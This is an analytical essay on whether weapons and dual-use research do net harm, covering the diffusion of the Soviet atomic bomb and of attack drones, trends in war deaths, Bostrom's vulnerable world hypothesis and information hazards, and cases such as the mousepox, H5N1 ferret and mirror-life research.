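# Whether working on weapons and other dual-use technology does net harm

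## The question and how net harm is reckoned

Weapons research aims to design new or improved weapons, or the platforms and other systems that armed forces need to use them. Much other research has no such aim but produces tools or findings that somebody could use to cause harm, usually called dual-use technology. People who work in either field, or are considering it, have reason to wonder whether they will leave the world worse off. This worry dates back at least to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, cites evidence that several of its participants, and some people who might have joined, were unsure whether they ought to take part.

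The question in its common form comes from a list of the ten most harmful jobs, published in August 2015 by 80,000 Hours, which ranked weapons research sixth. 80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its careers guide, *80,000 Hours* (Todd 2017), describes it as an independent non-profit that began in Oxford in 2011.

80,000 Hours generally expected weapons research "to be very bad for the world", though it conceded that some new weapons are more targeted and less harmful than the old ones. It gave two reasons. First, new weapons technology spreads to both sides of a conflict over the medium term, which usually makes any remaining wars more destructive. Second, weapons researchers are among the people most likely to accidentally discover a technology that could destroy humanity. The charity gave nuclear and biological weapons as past examples, and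 added that nobody knows what other means of mass destruction remain to be discovered and "we are probably better off not knowing".

That is nearly the whole entry, which contains no figures and cites no cases beyond the two kinds of weapon. A later 80,000 Hours article, *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, again lists "weapons development" sixth of ten, and the charity describes the list as guesses, any of which could easily be wrong. The 2015 wording still circulates. In February 2026 a commenter quoted it in full beneath Nick's forum post *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War* (2026), which urged 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The argument is short, influential and mostly unsupported as it stands, so it deserves careful examination.

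### Two senses of dual use

In export control, "dual use" means having both civil and military uses. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's rules, includes software and technology in this definition. The EU's control list runs from nuclear materials and lasers to computers and marine equipment. Exporters also need permission for unlisted items meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

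Ethicists and biologists mostly use the term differently, for a single piece of work that has both beneficial and harmful uses. Douglas gives the most careful definition. A person faces a dual-use problem when they are deciding on a project that is likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, that knowledge has both morally desirable and morally undesirable uses, and the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether they may go ahead. Without the last condition, the definition would cover almost all research, since almost any knowledge has some bad use. The definition covers publishing existing findings as well as producing new ones, so a journal editor or a funder can face the problem too.

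Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, traced the term "dual-use" back to 1993, when it referred to products with legitimate applications that were also used in weapons of mass destruction. Biology did much to change its meaning. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* gives the example of a 2004 American policy report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which treated research itself as the source of concern, whereas earlier policies had concentrated on stopping the spread of equipment and materials.

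These meanings classify some cases differently. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens mention a quantum brain scanner that checks service personnel for blast damage, a military use that is hard to call harmful. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, recounts two American cases from 2014, neither of them military, in which people distilled ricin, a poison from castor beans, in plots to kill someone they knew. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens complain that some definitions treat "civilian" as good and "military" as bad. They are right to object, at least for anyone trying to work out net harm, because such definitions assume the answer.

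Weapons research differs from civilian research open to misuse in its aim. Dstl's *Weapons*, a page from the British government's defence laboratory, describes weapons research on hypersonic concepts, which are very fast missiles that could travel further or strike before an adversary has time to react. Two 2011 studies on H5N1 bird flu, which Evans discusses at length, are examples of civilian research open to misuse. People caught the wild virus only from birds, and it had a case-fatality rate of 59 per cent. The studies showed that scientists could modify it to pass between ferrets, which stand in for humans in influenza research. Supporters of this kind of work said that it would raise awareness of pandemic strains and help with drugs and vaccines. Harm would come only if somebody misused the results or the virus escaped.

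The missile's capacity to do harm is the product, and even its benefits, such as deterring an attack, depend on that capacity, whereas the virus's capacity to do harm is an unwanted extra. The 2015 entry covered only weapons researchers, but the concern it raises about accidentally discovering something terrible plainly applies to the flu laboratory too.

### A field, a worker and a wrong

80,000 Hours included weapons research in a list of harmful jobs. Its reasons concern weapons technology as a whole, and many readers will finish the entry believing that it would be wrong to take such a job. But the claims that the technology is harmful, that a job working on it is harmful, and that taking the job is wrong don't follow from one another without further argument.

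Work does net harm when its harms exceed its benefits, both compared with what would have happened without it. A field can do net harm overall even if many of the jobs in it do not. In finance, which employs some six million people in the United States in everything from legal compliance to trading, 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs do harm, others do good and many are roughly neutral. Jobs in defence laboratories are similarly mixed. Dstl studies both how Britain might use hypersonic weapons and how to protect its forces from them, and someone could spend a career there working only on protection.

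Whether one more worker does net harm is a separate question from whether the industry does, and usually a harder one. *Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic*, an essay on choosing careers, works through the case of a recruit to the oil industry. How much carbon that person adds depends on how far an extra applicant changes the company's hiring, and how far the hiring changes the amount of oil it pumps. The net harm also depends on whether cheaper oil displaces coal, which is dirtier, and on how much cheap energy helps people in poverty. Someone could therefore be certain that the oil industry harms the world and still have very little idea what effect a single petroleum engineer has.

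Whether a job does net harm is a separate question from whether taking it is wrong. 80,000 Hours holds that everybody should refuse a job that does more harm than good, but it also allows that some jobs that do more good than harm may be impermissible. It compares these to a surgeon killing one person and using the organs to save five. The philosopher John Forge objects to weapons research on similar grounds. He argues that it is the first step in producing the means to harm, and that harming without justification is always wrong. A person who agrees with Forge could accept a favourable estimate of the consequences and still turn the job down. Doing harm in a job also doesn't always mean that taking it was wrong. A doctor who makes an honest mistake may seriously harm a patient, but few people would conclude that it was wrong to become a doctor.

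### Writing down the sum

Some scientists have denied that they need to think about consequences at all. Roger Guillemin, a Nobel laureate, responded to a magazine story on cruise missiles by saying that the use and misuse of knowledge was a matter for politicians, engineers and technologists. Douglas calls this attitude scientific isolationism. Most of us think that a company selling household chemicals should consider whether a customer means to make illegal drugs with them, and that an arms manufacturer should consider who is buying. Douglas argues that the same presumption should apply to scientists, because scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses. He finds that the best reply, an appeal to a division of moral labour, supports only a very weak form of isolationism with little practical importance. Guillemin's view would not excuse weapons researchers in any case, because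 he classed missile development as engineering, and he accepted that engineers must consider how knowledge is used.

So the consequences need reckoning, and the usual method is to multiply how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. Evans quotes the ethicists Miller and Selgelid, who measure the danger of a research programme in this way and admit that the measure is crude. Applied to weapons research and its neighbours, the method gives a short formula:

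**Net effect = B − W − pC**

B is the benefit of the work, counting attacks deterred, lives spared by more accurate weapons, and civilian technology. W is the harm done through the use and spread of the results, by their makers or by anyone else who obtains them. C is the size of the catastrophe that an accidental discovery could bring about, and p is the chance that the work leads to it, which requires that somebody make the discovery and that something then go wrong with it. B, W and C must be in the same unit, such as lives, and all four quantities are relative to a world without the work. The work does net harm if B − W − pC is below zero.

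The 2015 argument fits into this easily. Spread belongs in W, accidental discovery is pC, and the concession about more targeted weapons makes W smaller. But apart from that concession, 80,000 Hours listed no benefits, so B is missing, and a claim about net harm can't be settled without it.

C has its own term because it behaves so differently from W. In an invented example, a research programme saves 500 lives and causes 300 deaths through use and spread, for a net gain of 200 lives before the last term is included. C is eight billion, roughly everyone alive, because 80,000 Hours had the destruction of humanity in mind. If the programme has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing that, pC is 800 lives and the net effect falls to minus 600, so a catastrophe that will almost certainly never happen outweighs everything else in the sum.

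At one in a hundred million, though, pC is only 80 lives and the programme has a net gain of 120 lives. The programme breaks even when p equals (B − W)/C, here one in forty million. Nobody has a record of past research long enough to tell whether a given laboratory's risk is above or below that chance. Counting the people who would have lived in later centuries makes C larger and so lowers the break-even chance.

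This is a reason to be suspicious of the formula when it is used carelessly. If C is large enough, a critic can condemn almost any research by assuming a tiny p. A defender can likewise claim an enormous benefit by assuming that the research makes a catastrophe very slightly less likely, for example through a better vaccine or an earlier warning. Neither has shown anything, because each has only assumed a probability. A more useful argument would explain what sort of work raises the chance of a catastrophic discovery, and how.

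The formula describes a programme or a field. For one person, the relevant quantity is their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if they do the work and what happens if they don't. This is ΔB − ΔW − (Δp)C, where Δ is the change that the person makes. It can differ from the programme's average per employee. If the programme above employs 300 people and has a net effect of minus 600 lives, the average is minus two lives each, but a recruit's figure could be close to zero if someone equally able would have taken the post, or positive if the recruit is more careful than that other person and so lowers p. Timing also matters, because a scientist who finds in 2030 what others would have found in 2035 is responsible for the effects, good or bad, of having the discovery five years earlier. The comparison also includes what the person would have done if they had declined the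 job.

Even honest estimates of these numbers tend to be biased in certain directions. Evans notes that people give too much weight to goods that are close to them, such as a scientist's enjoyment of the work. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Manhattan Project's scientists, said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and only afterwards argue about what to do with it. Someone who thinks this way isn't well placed to estimate W.

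Evans also thinks that the multiplication hides how benefits come about. The flu studies can save people through a vaccine only if other scientists build on them, companies make enough doses, regulators test the product and nurses give it to people, some of them in poor countries where supply is doubtful. A failure at any step can reduce B to very little. Some harmful uses are just as elaborate, but a lone attacker may not need anyone's cooperation. A researcher applies two standards if they credit their work with the full value of a vaccine but discount the harm because misuse would be difficult.

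There is no agreed procedure for catching such errors. The World Health Organization has published guidance on dual-use research in the life sciences, including checklists, but its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks of such research against its benefits. Many journals now assess manuscripts themselves, and their practices vary.

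## How new weapons spread and whether that makes war more destructive

The first reason that 80,000 Hours gave in 2015 was that rivals get hold of a new weapon over the "medium term", which the charity did not define, and that wars then become more destructive. These two claims need separate evidence, because a weapon could spread quickly and change very little, or do terrible damage even if only its inventor had it for decades.

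A state can get another country's weapon by buying it, stealing the designs, recruiting the people who made it, or capturing a working example and taking it apart. Sometimes it only needs to learn that the weapon works, because that removes the biggest doubt about paying to develop one. Big programmes use several of these routes at once. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, describes China's armed forces as mostly absorbing inventions from elsewhere, through reverse engineering, purchase and theft, and by drawing on China's own civilian industry.

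### The Soviet bomb

Historians have studied the Soviet atomic bomb in great detail, and most of these routes played some part in its development. The story starts with an ordinary scientific paper that the physicist Rudolf Peierls published early in the Second World War. It covered how to calculate critical mass, the amount of material that an explosive chain reaction needs. In 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch, both refugees in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would take kilograms of highly enriched uranium rather than tons. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same paper to arrive at ten kilograms. The historian David Holloway recounts this in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), and adds that Peierls had wondered whether to publish.

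Soviet nuclear research largely stopped after Germany invaded in June 1941. American secrecy helped revive it. The physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

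Spies had already supplied better evidence. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium, and by October its report had reached Moscow, almost certainly from John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London. Nobody acted on it. The German army was closing in on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in September 1942, but it stayed small. Holloway estimates that it had about a thousand people, perhaps fewer, in early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

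After the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way, including about 200,000 who mined uranium in Eastern Europe. Kurchatov already had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had passed on in June 1945. Kurchatov followed the American route, but Khariton's team checked everything independently because they couldn't be sure Fuchs was reliable. The Soviet experimental reactor started up in December 1946, and a reactor for producing plutonium started up in June 1948. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a twenty-kiloton bomb near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

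The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, much sooner than most well-placed Americans had expected. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would take 15 to 20 years. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five years, which was closer but still too long. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that CIA analysts were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date three weeks after the test, and three days before President Truman announced it.

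Groves had sensible reasons for his view. He had secretly cornered 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that a ruined economy could build a nuclear industry. Gordin thinks Groves correctly identified what would slow the Soviets down most but failed to allow for Stalin, who could starve the civilian economy to get a bomb.

The Americans also tried to keep German materials out of Soviet hands. They removed about a thousand tons of uranium oxide from territory that the Soviets were due to occupy, and bombed the plant that had made uranium metal for the German project. Khariton still found a hundred tons of oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year on the first Soviet reactor. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* records that Nicolaus Riehl, of the company that owned the bombed plant, left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. He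 became a leading figure in making uranium metal there.

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project run from months to a couple of years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put Fuchs's contribution at one to two years, according to a November 1950 newspaper report (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). Holloway estimated "months or even years", as reported by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), and Kurchatov wrote that espionage had let him bypass many laborious phases of the work. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, reject the idea that intelligence officers rather than physicists produced the bomb. Both Khariton and the secret-service veterans he was answering had an obvious interest in claiming credit for their own profession.

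The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can quantify how much spying helped the Soviet bomb project, because the Soviets redid all the work independently. He adds that most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the enriched uranium or plutonium. The spies supplied some information about those processes, but the Soviets had to work out most of them alone.

The hydrogen bomb provides a rough test of whether the Soviet Union depended on stolen information. Fuchs's information about it was misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. Yet the Soviet Union tested a 1.6-megaton device in November 1955, three years after the first American one, a shorter gap than for the atomic bomb. The comparison isn't clean, because the Soviets had an industry and a trained workforce by then, but the shorter gap is hard to reconcile with dependence on theft.

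Scientists who worked on the atomic bomb could have done little to prevent its spread by keeping quiet. A Los Alamos physicist who never leaked a word still contributed to the demonstration at Hiroshima, which turned a thousand-person project into the Soviet state's first priority. According to Wellerstein, Groves and the better-informed generals wanted secrecy in order to make a rival's bomb later and more expensive, and it may have done so. But physicists in several countries were already thinking about a fission bomb before the Americans built one, so a Soviet bomb would probably have come eventually. The American programme brought it forward by an unknown number of years, and W, the term for harm through use and spread, should count those years.

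### Cheap drones and expensive jets

The atomic bomb took four years and an enormous workforce to reach a second country, but attack drones have spread with far less effort. In autumn 2022 Russia began firing the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies into its target and explodes, at Ukrainian cities. Russia bought the first ones, then set up a factory in Tatarstan to make its own version. The United States reverse-engineered a Shahed it had obtained, and an American company built a near copy called LUCAS. By December 2025 the US military had a squadron of these in the Middle East, at a reported price of about $35,000 each. Within roughly three years, the design had spread to two countries with much larger defence budgets than Iran's.

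Smaller drones spread even more easily, because soldiers and volunteers can assemble them from parts sold to hobbyists. Islamic State fighters were dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Iraq nearly a decade ago. In March 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned that year to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset. Russia also flies huge numbers of them, so neither side has kept the advantage for long.

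Other weapons have hardly spread at all. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's page on *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, summarises his influential explanation for the difference. A state that wants to adopt a military innovation needs the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Aircraft carriers demand a lot of both, and more than a century after the first one sailed, few navies operate them. A hobby drone costs little, and a person can learn to fly one in a few weeks. One *Book Review* of Horowitz's work notes that innovations often spread along an S-shaped curve, with a few early adopters and then a rush, so a weapon that has hardly spread may just be at an early stage.

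Andrea and Mauro Gilli go further in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), arguing that copying has become harder over time. They say latecomers did gain an advantage from using the leader's research for free, as many scholars had assumed, but when weapons were simpler. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, while China has spent years trying to bring its jet fighters up to American standards and still struggles.

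The Gillis attribute this to the number of small things that can go wrong. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they observe that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter, and that engines have troubled China's J-15. In War on the Rocks, they give a software defect rate of 5.9 per thousand lines of code, which they call relatively small. A modern fighter runs on millions of lines, and each million would contain 5,900 defects at that rate. A thief who copies the design files doesn't acquire the experience needed to find and fix them. This is why the Gillis told readers of The Washington Post to worry less about Chinese cyber-espionage. They make much the same argument about advanced unmanned aircraft, so the Shahed's history is a poor guide to how fast a stealthy, long-range drone would spread.

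The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) disputes this, pointing out that governments maintain export controls and anti-proliferation treaties, which they would hardly need if complexity alone kept weapons from spreading. It also faults the Gillis for not discussing the arms trade in depth. That omission is serious here because a country that could never design an advanced fighter can buy one if the maker is willing to sell. A researcher at a company with export customers therefore can't rely on a weapon being hard to copy to keep it from spreading.

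The Gillis ask whether China can match the United States, which is not the test that matters for net harm. A fighter with a mediocre engine and buggy software may be no match for an American jet but still be capable of bombing a town that has no air defences. Their evidence therefore counts heavily against the claim that rivals soon erase the first owner's military lead, but much less against the claim that more people end up with destructive weapons.

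### Whether wars have become deadlier

The usual figures for recent decades show a fall in the rate of deaths in war, although one might expect deaths to have climbed over the past two centuries if spreading weapons made wars more destructive. *Battle death rate is declining*, from HumanProgress, a website that makes the case for optimism about the world, gives a peak of 23 battle deaths per 100,000 people in 1953 and a fall of about 95 per cent by 2016. The rate rose for part of that period, from about 2 in the late 1950s to about 10 during the Vietnam War.

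The years since 2016 have been much worse. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026), whose definitions most researchers use, recorded about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025. It counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, eight of them between states, and both numbers were the highest since the series began in 1946. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths. Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500, many of them in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same programme's data but puts the year's total above 255,000, so these figures are approximate.

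The 2025 figures come to about 153,600 deaths, or roughly two per 100,000 people, excluding attacks on civilians and fighting between non-state groups. That rate is higher than in 2016 but less than a tenth of the 1953 rate.

Annual deaths from organized violence also change too fast for weapons technology to explain. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, by Davies, Engström and colleagues, reports 310,000 deaths in 2022 and 154,000 in 2023. The total halved mainly because the war in Ethiopia ended, and armies had much the same arsenals in both years. It rose to 188,000 in 2024, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The deadliest year since 1989 was 1994, when the killers in Rwanda relied largely on machetes and small arms.

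Counting only the dead also leaves out a lot of violence. In *Nonfatal Casualties and the Changing Costs of War*, a 2014 Belfer Center policy brief, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes that historically about three soldiers were wounded for each one killed. For the United States the ratio is now between ten and seventeen, because soldiers are healthier to begin with, wear body armour, reach hospital by helicopter and get much better treatment there. Fazal finds that a 50 per cent decline in armed conflict since 1946, as measured by deaths, shrinks to less than 20 per cent once estimates of the wounded are included.

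The ratio of wounded to killed also affects which conflicts get into the datasets, because many researchers call a conflict a war only once it has caused 1,000 battle deaths. At the old ratio of three to one, a war that just reaches this threshold has about 4,000 dead and wounded, and at ten to one it has 11,000. Fazal, in *The Reports of War's Demise Have Been Somewhat Exaggerated*, admits that the correction is weaker for civil wars in poor countries, where most wars now happen and few soldiers can expect to be evacuated by helicopter. Even so, a measure of what weapons do to people should include the wounded, who are left out of the well-known graphs showing a decline in battle deaths.

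In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, made the most thorough case against the idea that war is fading. He was responding to Steven Pinker's argument that violence of nearly every kind has been falling for centuries. Braumoeller noted that war sizes appear to follow a power law, in which the number of wars of size x is proportional to x raised to a negative power. Most wars are therefore small, but giant ones are much less rare than a bell curve would imply, and several quiet decades can easily happen by chance. He tested whether the period since the Second World War has been quiet enough to rule out chance, and found that it has not. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his conclusion that conflicts started less often after the Cold War, but that he could find no other downward trend in two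 hundred years.

He also estimated that if people go on fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 per cent chance that at least one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle. The risk for each war is a little under 0.3 per cent. Even at that level of risk, there is an 87 per cent chance of a century without such a war, and people living through it might well conclude that the danger had passed. Aaron Clauset reached a similar result in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), which compares the historical record with simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changes. He estimated that the post-war quiet would have to last another century or more before it counted as strong evidence of a change.

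Critics reply that failing to detect a change does not show that there wasn't one, particularly when giant wars are so rare. Pinker told National Geographic that Braumoeller had lumped minor exchanges of fire together with real wars. Results also depend on how deaths are measured. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online course on conflict data, finds no trend in total deaths per war between 1816 and 2014, but a fall when deaths are divided by world population or by the population of the countries fighting. Including civil wars and moving the dividing line from 1945 to 1950 also strengthen the case for a real decline.

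*The Decline of Conventional War* (The Dupuy Institute, 2023) shows that two datasets give opposite results for the nineteenth century. Wars began at their lowest rate then according to the standard Correlates of War dataset, and at their highest according to the newer Project Mars. This is largely because Correlates of War leaves out many wars against peoples whom European governments didn't recognise as states.

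Recent events support Braumoeller's caution. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepted that wars between states had not become rarer over two centuries, but was hopeful because there had been almost none in the seventeen years since 2003. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years after this was published.

This evidence does not show how much difference weapons make. The number of deaths in a war also depends on how many people fight, how long governments keep going, what they are willing to do to civilians and how good the doctors are. To isolate the effect of weapons, a researcher would need to compare similar wars with and without a given weapon, and such pairs are rare. Death rates can fall even when weapons make each battle deadlier, if something else is making battles rarer, and can rise even when weapons spare lives, if governments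 are starting more wars.

Battle-death figures also miss the danger posed by the worst weapons. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the Soviet bomb adds no deaths to any of these series, although it created the possibility of a war far deadlier than any they record. The figures therefore can't show whether the spread of nuclear weapons was harmful.

### When spread cancels the first owner's gain

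The fact that weapons spread is not enough to show that developing them does net harm. Suppose a new weapon saves g lives a year during the L years when only one side has it, and causes d additional deaths a year once both sides do. After both sides have had it for T years, the additional deaths outnumber the lives saved if dT is greater than gL.

In a hypothetical case, a weapon saves 100 lives a year during the four years when only its first owner has it, then causes 20 extra deaths a year once others have it too. After 20 years of shared possession, those deaths cancel the gain of 400 lives. If the first owner's lead had lasted 25 years, the gain would be 2,500 lives and would take 125 years to cancel, by which time the weapon would be obsolete. But the weapon may also cause a net loss of life from the beginning, since the first owner may use it for conquest.

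Some military technology does good on every side as it spreads. Fazal notes that American guidelines for treating wounded soldiers at the front have caught on around the world. Weapons as hard to copy as a stealth fighter take rivals a long time to match, so the risk of spread is a weak reason to refuse work on them unless the makers intend to export. How the first owner uses the aircraft then matters more.

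Cheap attack drones fit the 2015 argument much better. Their lead is very short, almost anyone can afford them, and they let armed groups strike at distances that used to require an air force. But there is no estimate of d. Nobody knows how many of the 94,700 people who died in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025 would have lived if neither side had drones, because both armies would have fired more artillery instead.

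For nuclear weapons, d depends almost entirely on how much shared possession changes the probability of war. The American monopoly lasted four years, and its end helped prompt NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that, as Burr recounts, called for massive military spending in response. If, to use invented numbers again, shared possession adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a war that kills 100 million people, then d is 100,000 lives a year, more than the deaths recorded in Ukraine in 2025. Someone who believes that two nuclear-armed sides deter each other from fighting would put d below zero, and the record since 1949 is too short to disprove either view.

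## Accidental discovery of means of mass destruction

The other reason 80,000 Hours gave against weapons research is that somebody might stumble on a way to destroy humanity. This reason would apply even if rivals never copied anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this sort of worry at length in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though about technology in general.

### Drawing from the urn

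Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology, so if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.

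Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out for a walk in 1933. He had no way of knowing that the materials for a bomb would be so hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Among millions of people, a few would have wanted to destroy a city out of hatred, to extort money, or just to see what happened, and no government could have stopped all of them.

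Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

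Our survival so far is weak evidence that we won't accidentally discover a means of mass destruction. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n independent trials, its chance per trial could still be as high as about 3/n. After 1,000 major inventions without a disaster, the risk could still be 0.3 per cent per invention, and at that rate the chance of getting through the next 1,000 is about 5 per cent. Also, if someone had already made such a discovery, there might be no survivors to observe it.

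In the simplest version of the urn, nobody can guess a ball's colour before drawing it. If invention were like that, weapons research would be no more dangerous than botany, and the only safe course would be to stop inventing altogether. Bostrom thinks that stopping is hopeless and would itself be a catastrophe, so he suggests that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour. The 2015 argument depends on something similar, because it requires weapons laboratories to be drawing from a part of the urn where black balls are more common.

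### What "better off not knowing" assumes

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. A forum page on his types of information hazards distinguishes several, including data hazards and idea hazards. The genetic sequence of a lethal germ is a data hazard because it gives an attacker the details. With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to create a risk. Drawing attention to something already known can also be hazardous. The Soviet atomic project benefited both from the data Klaus Fuchs handed over and from the idea conveyed by the news from Hiroshima.

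Even if there are information hazards, things we'd be better off not knowing, it doesn't follow that a particular person should stay out of a particular laboratory. One reason is that if others are close behind, staying away only delays the discovery. Bostrom thinks even a short delay can be worthwhile, because a protective technology might arrive before the dangerous one.

The knowledge also has to help attackers more than it helps defenders, and researchers need some idea in advance of which findings to avoid. Finally, not knowing has to be safe, which it sometimes isn't. If an experiment could destroy the world, the experimenters are better off knowing that before they run it.

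### The atmosphere, the mice, the ferrets and the mirror cell

In 1942, the Manhattan Project physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth, and wondered whether it could start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans that would end all life. Robert Oppenheimer notified his superior and ordered further calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, confirmed this.

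The physicists were right that time, but in 1954 American weapons scientists badly miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. They expected six megatons, with a range of four to eight, but it yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing to the reaction. The fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom remarks that we may count ourselves lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

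Teller's question counts against the view that ignorance is safer, because the physicists were going to test the bomb anyway and not knowing the answer would have protected nobody. But Castle Bravo supports the worry about weapons research, because competent people missed something important about a device they had designed themselves.

The 2001 mousepox experiment is a purer case of accidental discovery. Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra were trying to turn the mousepox virus into a contraceptive to control the mice that plague Australian farms. A gene they added to improve the effect made the virus kill mice that normally survive it, including some vaccinated ones. The team published the result. Mousepox doesn't make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, and the obvious fear was that somebody could make the same change to smallpox and defeat the vaccine.

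The two ferret studies of 2011 and 2012 were accidental in a much weaker sense. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that both teams wanted to know which genetic changes would let H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals, so that health agencies could watch for those changes in nature. Both teams found such changes, and an American advisory board asked them to halt publication while it examined the risk that somebody would use the details to make a weapon. In early 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted more than eight months. Both papers came out that year.

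Supporters of the ferret work often said that its most valuable finding was that only a few mutations were needed. That finding is also an idea hazard, because anyone who had heard about the research would have known that it could be done, even if the papers had left out the list of mutations.

Mirror life is the one case here in which researchers stopped before anyone had made what they feared. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right hand. A mirror microbe would be built from the opposite forms, and immune systems might not recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a microbe could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it, and urged their colleagues not to create one. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell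 and gave it up. The group thought a mirror microbe was probably at least a decade away.

In July 2026 the American government barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. No government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, and scientists still disagreed about a ban, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over the American rules. The December 2024 warning was also an information hazard, because it publicized a possible weapon. Publishing such a warning is easier to justify when the weapon would take experts years to build than when it needs only glass and a battery.

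### Weapons laboratories and civilian ones

Only the two nuclear cases came from a weapons programme. The mousepox team was working on pest control. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* records that the ferret teams were at universities and a medical centre and had funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Mirror life came from basic biology research.

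The charity's examples, nuclear and biological weapons, don't fit its claim well either. Szilard wasn't working on weapons when he thought of the chain reaction, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in a civilian laboratory in Berlin in 1938. The Manhattan Project then set out to build what civilian physics had shown to be possible, so the bomb was not an accidental discovery. Makers of biological weapons have also mostly started with diseases that doctors already knew.

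These are only a few famous cases, though, and weapons programmes keep their findings secret. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and much of what outsiders know about it came from defectors. If one of its laboratories had made a discovery like the mousepox one, it might never have been published. There are also far more civilian biologists than weapons scientists, so civilian science could produce most of the alarming discoveries even if each weapons scientist were more likely to make one, and nobody has the figures to tell whether that is the case.

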